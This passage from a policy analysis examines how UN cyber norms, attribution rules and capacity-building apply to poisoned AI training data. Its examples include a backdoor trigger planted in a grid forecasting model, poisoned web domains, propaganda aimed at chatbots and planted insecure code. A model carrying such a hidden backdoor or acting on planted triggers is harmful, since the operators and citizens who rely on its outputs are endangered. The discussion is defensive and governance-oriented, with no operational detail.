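Attackers rarely work from their own territory, and the altered pictures might be stored on a rented server in a country that has no part in the attack. Under norm (c), a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs".

According to the experts' commentary, the affected state should notify the other state, which should acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps within its capacity to investigate and end the activity. Acknowledging the message does not mean accepting the accusation. The notified state need not monitor everything on its networks, and it is not responsible for an attack just because the attack came from its territory. The commentary also covers attacks that only pass through a country, which could matter if the grid attacker sends the trigger through foreign servers.

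Taking the pictures offline would protect models trained on future downloads, but not models already trained on the pictures. The notified state might also reply that the owner of a web domain may show any picture there, and that it has therefore seen no evidence of a wrongful act.

Governments disagree on whether norm (c) is legally binding. Kastelic reports that Israel and Portugal treated it as a voluntary expectation, while the Netherlands, the European Union and Iran considered it a legal duty. If it is a legal duty, a state that ignored a well-founded warning would be breaking the law.

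### Whether the acts are unlawful

Norms (c) and (f) both depend on a breach of international law, so applying these voluntary norms requires interpreting the law they were meant to supplement. States agree that the UN Charter applies to ICTs, as do the bans on force and on intervention in another state's affairs. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) notes that states still differ on how these rules work in practice, including on sovereignty and state responsibility.

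A blackout is the strongest case, because many governments would consider calling it a use of force if people died as a result. States agreed in the final report that conduct short of force may violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention, "depending on the circumstances". Britain has held that sovereignty alone does not prohibit particular cyber operations, while France considers that it can. Until it causes a blackout, the backdoor resembles espionage, which international law does not clearly forbid.

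The domains case is weaker. The attacker bought the domains legally and did not break into any computers. The damage appears later, inside private companies' models in several countries, so it is unclear which state is the victim. On the French view, harmful effects on French territory might be enough. On the British view, they probably would not be, unless the attacker was trying to coerce a government.

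The propaganda case also lacks coercion. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion, and an article that misleads a chatbot does not coerce a government. A rule against such articles could also conflict with norm (e), on human rights. In their commentary on that norm, the experts recall the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Elections might be an exception, because the experts listed electoral processes as possible critical infrastructure, and a campaign that made chatbots give voters the wrong polling date might impair those processes.

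In 2025 states recorded concern about covert information campaigns in the chapter on threats rather than the one on norms. Russia had proposed a norm against using ICTs for "hostile information campaigns" to interfere in other states' affairs. This norm would fit the propaganda case better than any existing one. If a government directed the Pravda network, the norm would cover the network's campaign to spread Russian state media's stories. But it would also let any government call foreign criticism hostile, which is a good reason to reject it.

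### Proving who did it

Norm (b) concerns attribution, which means establishing who was behind an incident. States should consider all relevant information before accusing anyone. According to the checklist annexed to the 2024 United Nations report, this information includes the incident's technical features, its scale and impact, the wider context, and the results of consultations between the states concerned.

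A poisoned model gives investigators less evidence than an ordinary intrusion, after which they can examine malware, server logs and stolen passwords. The weights do not record who wrote a training example, and the web page used to plant a trigger may be long gone by the time someone uses it. Domain registrations and payments can help identify the attacker, but an unusual buyer may be harmless, like the domain speculator Carlini and colleagues found.

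The grid operator at least knows its supplier, but it still has to show that the supplier planted the behaviour and that a government was behind it. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek showed how hard it is to prove that a behaviour was planted, since the insecure code the model wrote may have been a side effect of training. The download records that the British code of practice recommends would therefore be useful as evidence as well as for repairs.

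Governments also disagree on how much proof an accusation needs. The 2021 experts wrote that accusations "should be substantiated". Russia said they must rest on "undisputable technical facts", which Kastelic sees as a departure from the voluntary wording. That standard would be almost impossible to meet for a poisoned model. China, Cuba and Pakistan wanted an impartial international body to handle attribution, and Viet Nam suggested agreed technical standards. Such standards could help with models even without a new body, for example by specifying how investigators should preserve a copy of the weights and repeat each other's tests.

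A country without its own investigators can work with partners to attribute an attack. According to the United Nations transcript of 21 July 2026, Tonga told the Global Mechanism that it had joined Australia and New Zealand in attributing a ransomware attack on its health ministry to an affiliate of a known group.

### Existing norms or a treaty

At the same meeting, the United States wanted the forum to focus on implementing the eleven norms and opposed making it "a vehicle for new legally binding agreements". It argued that such an agreement is impossible while some members are attacking others, and warned against "searching for gaps that do not exist". The uncertain status of data sets under norm (i) is a small gap, but states could close it without a treaty.

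Russia wants binding agreements. It has proposed a UN convention on international information security together with Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. Early in the working group, it argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most advanced ICT capabilities. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association on information security that took part in preparatory talks for the July session, adds that binding obligations could help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software and hardware.

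In *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, Rupp (2026) reports that the European Union and its partners strongly oppose the convention. Some governments worried that a thematic group on international law would give Russia a platform to promote it. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States have argued that the real problem is states that ignore existing rules.

Making the norms binding would solve the smaller part of the problem of poisoned data. A treaty that banned hidden functions outright would give the grid's owners a firmer legal claim, because they would no longer have to show that planting a backdoor breaks some other rule. But it would not help them find the backdoor or prove who put it there, and inspectors could not verify compliance, since no scanner can show that a large model is free of hidden functions. Negotiators would also still have to decide whether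 a data set counts as a product.

States could instead adopt a norm specifically on AI. In March 2024 South Africa proposed one to protect against "AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems". It is the only proposal Kastelic collected that names AI systems as targets. Bangladesh later suggested a norm on transparent and unbiased AI, and another against "monocultures" in ICT products. The second is relevant to the danger that many governments may adapt the same few models, which delegations rarely mention. States did not agree on any of these proposals.

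An easier route is to amend the checklist of practical actions for carrying out the norms, which states agreed in 2025 to keep updating until they can finalise it. Under norm (i), they could add that supply chains include models and the data used to train them. Japan and Italy have suggested lists of software components as a way to implement this norm, so a list that also covers models and data would be a modest extension. Even this might fail, because Cuba and Iran opposed the checklist, and Egypt, Russia and the United States had reservations about it.

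### Which AI questions belong in this forum

New Zealand warned the Global Mechanism in July 2026 against duplicating other UN work on AI and said it should take up only questions where it is "uniquely well placed to add value". Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) supports this but draws a different conclusion, that the Mechanism should build on the other discussions and, within its own field, recognise the security flaws of AI tools.

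Duplication burdens small delegations, which cannot staff every meeting. Rupp notes that the African Group backed a plan for three thematic groups partly to save resources. But duplication is a weak objection to discussing poisoned data, because no other UN forum is responsible for the eleven norms. If the Global Mechanism does not decide whether norm (i) covers training data, nobody will. The objection applies more strongly to Bangladesh's proposal on biased AI, because bias is a general question of AI governance even when nobody has attacked the model.

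### What states that import models would need

A state needs some capacity to follow any of the norms. A government cannot report a backdoor it cannot find, or answer another state's warning if none of its staff understand it. Malawi told the July meeting that many developing countries lack skilled staff, digital forensics, technical resources and steady funding, and struggle to respond to even one incident. Kiribati spoke of small states with "the thinnest technical workforce".

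Capacity-building, the UN's term for training and practical help, has mostly meant national strategies, incident response teams and legal expertise. Countries that import their AI models would need more specific help. The cheapest form is a trustworthy list of the hashes and signing keys of widely used models, so that an official can check a download in a minute. Standard contract clauses, which would also cost little, could oblige a supplier to disclose where its training data came from, announce every change to a hosted model, and hand over evidence after an incident.

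Testing takes specialists, computing power and clean models for comparison, and few small governments could justify their own laboratory. If thirty countries use the same ten models, testing separately would take 300 examinations, while a regional laboratory could do ten and share the results. It would need to test further whenever a country fine-tuned its copy.

Some of the testing has to be local. CrowdStrike found the weaknesses in the code DeepSeek generated by mentioning subjects sensitive in China in its prompts. A foreign laboratory may not know which village, party or border dispute to mention, or have anyone who can write the prompt in the right language. Training local officials to write such tests would probably be more useful than teaching them the mathematics of backdoor scanners.

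The helper may also have interests of its own. The United States told the July meeting that American industry's expertise could help close gaps in other countries' capacity. That expertise is valuable, but a government that worries about an American model should not have to rely on its maker to test it. The same applies to Chinese models and Chinese help. The 2021 experts wanted capacity-building to be politically neutral, and in their commentary on norm (c) they warned states not to use assistance as an opportunity for malicious activity against the recipient. A laboratory that several governments fund and staff together would be easier to trust.

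Funding is uncertain. In 2024 states agreed to study a voluntary UN fund, mainly to bring experts from developing countries to meetings, though it could serve other purposes. Delegations were still calling for the fund in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Russia has proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices. States could use one of these to rehearse the grid case, in which a forecast suddenly goes wrong and the supplier denies everything.

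For some countries, AI security will rightly come after more basic needs. Kiribati's capital received its first submarine cable only last year, and its delegation worried most about damage to that cable, fraud, and ransomware. A government in this position can avoid much of the danger by not using imported models where a wrong answer could cut the power, at least until someone it trusts has tested them and its own staff can run the service without them.
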